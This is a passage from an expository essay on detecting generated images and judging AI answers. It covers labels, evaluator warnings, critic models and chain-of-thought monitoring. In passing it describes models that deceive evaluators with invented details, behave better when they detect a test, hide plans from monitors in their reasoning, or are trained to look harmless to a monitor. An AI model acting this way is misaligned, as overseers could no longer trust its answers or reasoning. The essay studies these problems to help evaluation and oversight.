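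The effect on real pictures matters because most pictures people see are probably still real. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and others in which training raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on generated faces and lowered it by 5 points on real ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, overall accuracy would rise by 7.5 points. But if only one profile picture in 20 is generated, the improvement on generated faces adds 1 point to overall accuracy and the decline on real ones subtracts 4.75, so people make more mistakes. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the training is worthwhile only where more than a fifth of the pictures are generated.

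### Whether the lessons outlast the generator

Gray and colleagues did not retest their participants later, though they cite another training method whose effect lasted at least 20 days. The larger worry is that developers will remove the flaws people have learned to look for. Gray and colleagues cite two studies of passport photographs that blend two people's faces. Training helped when the photographs still had blurred hair and jawlines. It didn't help when researchers removed these flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

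Programs that detect generated images also do worse on generators they weren't trained on. The *Interpol review of detection of AI-generated image and video deepfakes, 2022-2025* reports that the best programs are almost perfect on generators they were trained on but 70 to 100% accurate on others. *SciFigDetect* (2026) found a much larger drop in a program trained to detect scientific figures from one generator, which scored 97.6% on that generator and 28.4% on another.

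People may generalize better than these programs, since someone who knows how shadows fall can check the shadows in any picture. The analysts' talk covered impossible shadows and reflections, objects that could not work and scenes that made no historical sense, as well as misshapen hands and teeth. Such signs might stay useful for longer than a stray middle tooth. But Gray, Rehman and Kamali all tested people on the same kinds of generator that their lessons covered, so we can't tell from their results how much of the benefit would carry over to a new one.

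Miller's lens model suggests that judges could be taught to treat good proportions and a familiar look as signs of a generated face, without relying on flaws. This might also stop working with a different generator, since Ivory's participants found Firefly faces slightly more distinctive than real ones.

### The same face under different labels

With a reliable label, viewers would not have to detect fakes themselves. Experimenters isolate a label's effect by attaching different labels to the same item. In *Deepfake smiles matter less*, Anna Eiserbeck and her colleagues showed 30 people photographs of smiling, neutral and angry faces. The word "REAL" or "FAKE" appeared before each face. Every photograph showed a real person, and across the experiment each was labelled "REAL" as often as "FAKE".

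Participants rated each expression from 1 (very negative) to 101 (very positive). Smiles averaged 75.0 when people thought they were real and 73.1 when they thought they were fake. The label made no reliable difference to neutral or angry faces. Smiles scored 26.9 points above neutral faces when people thought both were real and 25.7 points above when they thought both were fake, so the label reduced the difference by only about 5%. Participants were also rating how positive the smile looked, not whether they believed it.

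The brain recordings are weak evidence that people see a smile differently when it is labelled fake. Early responses distinguished smiles from neutral faces after the word "REAL" but not after "FAKE", but the researchers acknowledge that the change from one label to the other was not statistically significant. If the pattern in the ratings is general, a warning will be less effective against a generated picture meant to alarm people than against one meant to charm them.

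*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues, 2026) varied both the true source of the faces and their labels. The 30 participants saw real and generated faces marked "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, so some labels were false. Brain responses to real and generated faces did not differ clearly. Any label seemed to produce a stronger early response, and a false label seemed to produce a stronger later one, but the range of plausible values for each effect includes zero.

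The eye movements gave clearer results. With a label present, each look was about 5% shorter, and generated faces drew about 4% more looks, while the number for real faces hardly changed. But the researchers counted looks at any part of the picture, including the label in its corner, so participants may partly have been reading the label. Mitrevska and colleagues, who did not measure trust, conclude that viewers have no visible sign of a face's origin and must depend on the label. Their selection of faces counts against this, because they used only generated faces that earlier raters had consistently recognized as generated.

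Mitrevska and colleagues cite research in which putting warnings on some items made the unmarked ones more credible, even after people were told how the labelling worked. A fraudster could benefit by leaving the label off. Mitrevska and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Jakesch and others presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either a person or a machine. The machine label reduced trust only when readers believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and machine-written profiles.

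### Readers who already know they are reading a model

Evidence is mixed on whether labels change how people judge written sympathy. In Ruben's study, raters found the chatbot's replies more empathetic than the physicians' whichever label they saw. *Revealing the source* reports that generated replies lost their advantage in authenticity once raters knew where they came from. Labels may therefore affect how sincere sympathy seems more than how skilful it seems, although the two studies also used different raters and texts.

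Neither effect would be much use to evaluators, the people who rate, audit or test a model's answers. They already know that every answer comes from a model, so they would learn nothing from a label. Even a stern reminder would apply equally to true and false answers, so it could make evaluators more suspicious in general but not better at telling which answers are false.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and an evaluator, like the listener in the first section, accepts 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. A warning makes him stricter with every answer, so he accepts only 60% of the right ones. If his d′ stays at 0.59, he now accepts about 37% of the wrong ones. He accepts 11 wrong answers instead of 18, but rejects 28 right answers instead of 14, and his overall accuracy drops from 68% to 61%. The warning would make sense if accepting a wrong answer were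 much worse than rejecting a right one, as it might be with drug doses. Otherwise the evaluator needs better evidence about each answer.

### Taking the style out before rating

One way to stop a misleading cue from swaying evaluators is to hide it. Before anyone rates the answers, an editor or a second model could rewrite them all at the same length and in the same flat tone.

The lens model shows how much this could help. Suppose an evaluator notices two unrelated things about each answer, how well it survives a quick check and how confident it sounds. The check correlates 0.3 with being right and the tone not at all. If he gives tone twice as much weight as the check, his verdicts correlate with the truth at

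0.3 / √(1² + 2²) = 0.13

If he never sees the tone, his accuracy is 0.3. Removing this useless cue more than doubles his accuracy, even though he has no new information about the answer.

Tone is sometimes useful, however. Steyvers's participants judged answers better when the wording of the model's doubts matched its hidden probabilities, and a rewrite that deleted those doubts would remove that information. A safer method would replace the model's expressions of doubt with a number that researchers had tested against its past accuracy. Rewriting can also hide mistakes. Some of the untrained models in Wen's study contradicted themselves, which exposed their errors, and an editor who tidied the argument might remove the contradiction but keep the false conclusion.

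Developers could instead leave the answers unchanged and correct the ratings, by estimating how many points raters give for length or assertiveness and subtracting them. This works only if style and quality are unrelated. If thorough answers are longer because they contain more of what the reader needs, the correction penalizes them for including it.

No experiment described here compared evaluators who saw the original answers with evaluators who saw restyled ones. Lie-detection studies are a rough parallel. In those studies, judges who only heard the speakers did about as well as judges who also saw them. Hiding a distracting cue apparently helps little when the remaining cues are also weak. It should help most when evaluators can check something in the text, and it would not have exposed the invented statistics that persuaded Wen's evaluators.

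### Checkable claims, more time and a critic

In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, someone posted a generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. According to Kamali and colleagues, Network Rail stopped trains until it could inspect the bridge, delaying 32 services. The inspection could establish whether the bridge was damaged, no matter how convincing the picture was.

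An evaluator can ask a model for claims that someone could inspect in the same way, such as exact quotations with page numbers. Preferring detailed answers is a different, one-cue rule, which a model can satisfy by inventing details. References help only if somebody looks up at least some of them. If two of an answer's ten references are invented, checking three at random will expose at least one invention 53% of the time, and checking five will do so 78% of the time.

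Kamali and colleagues cite research in which searching online to verify misinformation made people more likely to believe it. The research did not study evaluators at work, but their searches could also turn up pages that repeat an error. Giving evaluators the original document is probably safer, as long as they have time to read it, which Wen's evaluators did not. A good experiment would randomly assign evaluators different amounts of time to judge the same answers, and give half of each group a searchable copy of the source.

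A second model might save some of that time by criticizing the first one's answer. Finding a mistake in a long program can take an hour, while confirming one that the second model has pointed out may take a minute. The method doesn't help if a criticism is as hard to check as the answer, because the evaluator then has two persuasive texts to judge instead of one.

A mistaken critic could also lead evaluators to reject right answers, much as the false explanations in Danry's study made people doubt true headlines. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to give some evaluators a critic and others none, include right answers that the critic wrongly criticises, and compare d′ between the groups. Counting only the errors that evaluators caught would make even a critic that objected to everything look useful.

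### Known answers and repeated questions

Evaluators can also judge a model without relying on how its answers read. The simplest way is to ask it many questions whose answers they already know. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer but got 70 out of 100 right would be overconfident on questions of that kind, however candid it sounded, because chance could plausibly move the score by only about nine points either way.

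A test like this measures an average, so it can't show whether a particular new answer is right. The result may not apply to harder questions, which often nobody can mark. A low score could reflect either ignorance or deception. A model that detects a test might also behave better during it than in ordinary use.

Evaluators can test a model without knowing the right answers by asking it the same question in several ways. For example, the accuracy gap between Ibrahim's warm models and the originals grew when users stated a mistaken belief. An evaluator who asked each question with and without such a statement could notice the model's answers change.

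When a model answers the same question several times, agreement among its answers is less informative than disagreement. If it has no information about the answer and picks at random among four options, three separate attempts will agree only one time in 16. But if it learned a common misconception from its training text, it may repeat the same wrong answer every time. Training can also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate, as happened with Wen's question-answering models.

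Measurements inside a model have sometimes worked, as with the hidden probabilities in Steyvers's study, and sometimes failed, as with the detector that Wen's team borrowed. That detector had worked on a deliberately planted fault but did not work on the team's models. A detector therefore needs testing on failures that arose differently from those used to build it, much as what viewers have learned about faces needs testing on images from a new generator.

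### Reading a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can check this text for signs of a plan to mislead. The model's manner may still influence the judge, since the model produces this text too, and the check helps only as long as the text reflects how the model reached its answer.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty shaping their written reasoning even when asked to. This gave some reason to trust that reasoning, since a model that can't easily control it will find it hard to hide a plan there.

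Later results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing anything out and how well they can control what they do write. Better initial training and some design changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' text could increase the second. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that as models grow more capable, they will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

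The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, came to a similar view in December. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. AISI also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. Evaluators can still treat an openly stated plan to deceive as a serious warning, but they can't take innocent-looking reasoning as proof of honesty.

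Training might reverse some of this decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that is informative about their own output. They used mutual information, which is the amount by which reading one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty after reading the reasoning

If a model is equally likely to answer yes or no, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. If the reasoning lets the reader predict the answer with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53 bits. Bakker and Anwar tried this approach on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and monitoring improved in all three. The approach also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

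However, readers can predict a model's answer from its reasoning without learning why the model gives it. A well-argued case for a false answer would score highly on this measure because it makes the answer easy to predict. An advantage of the method is that it does not reward a model for satisfying a monitor. Training that does can teach a model to look harmless to the monitor without making it safer, and one of the three models had become harder to read after such training.
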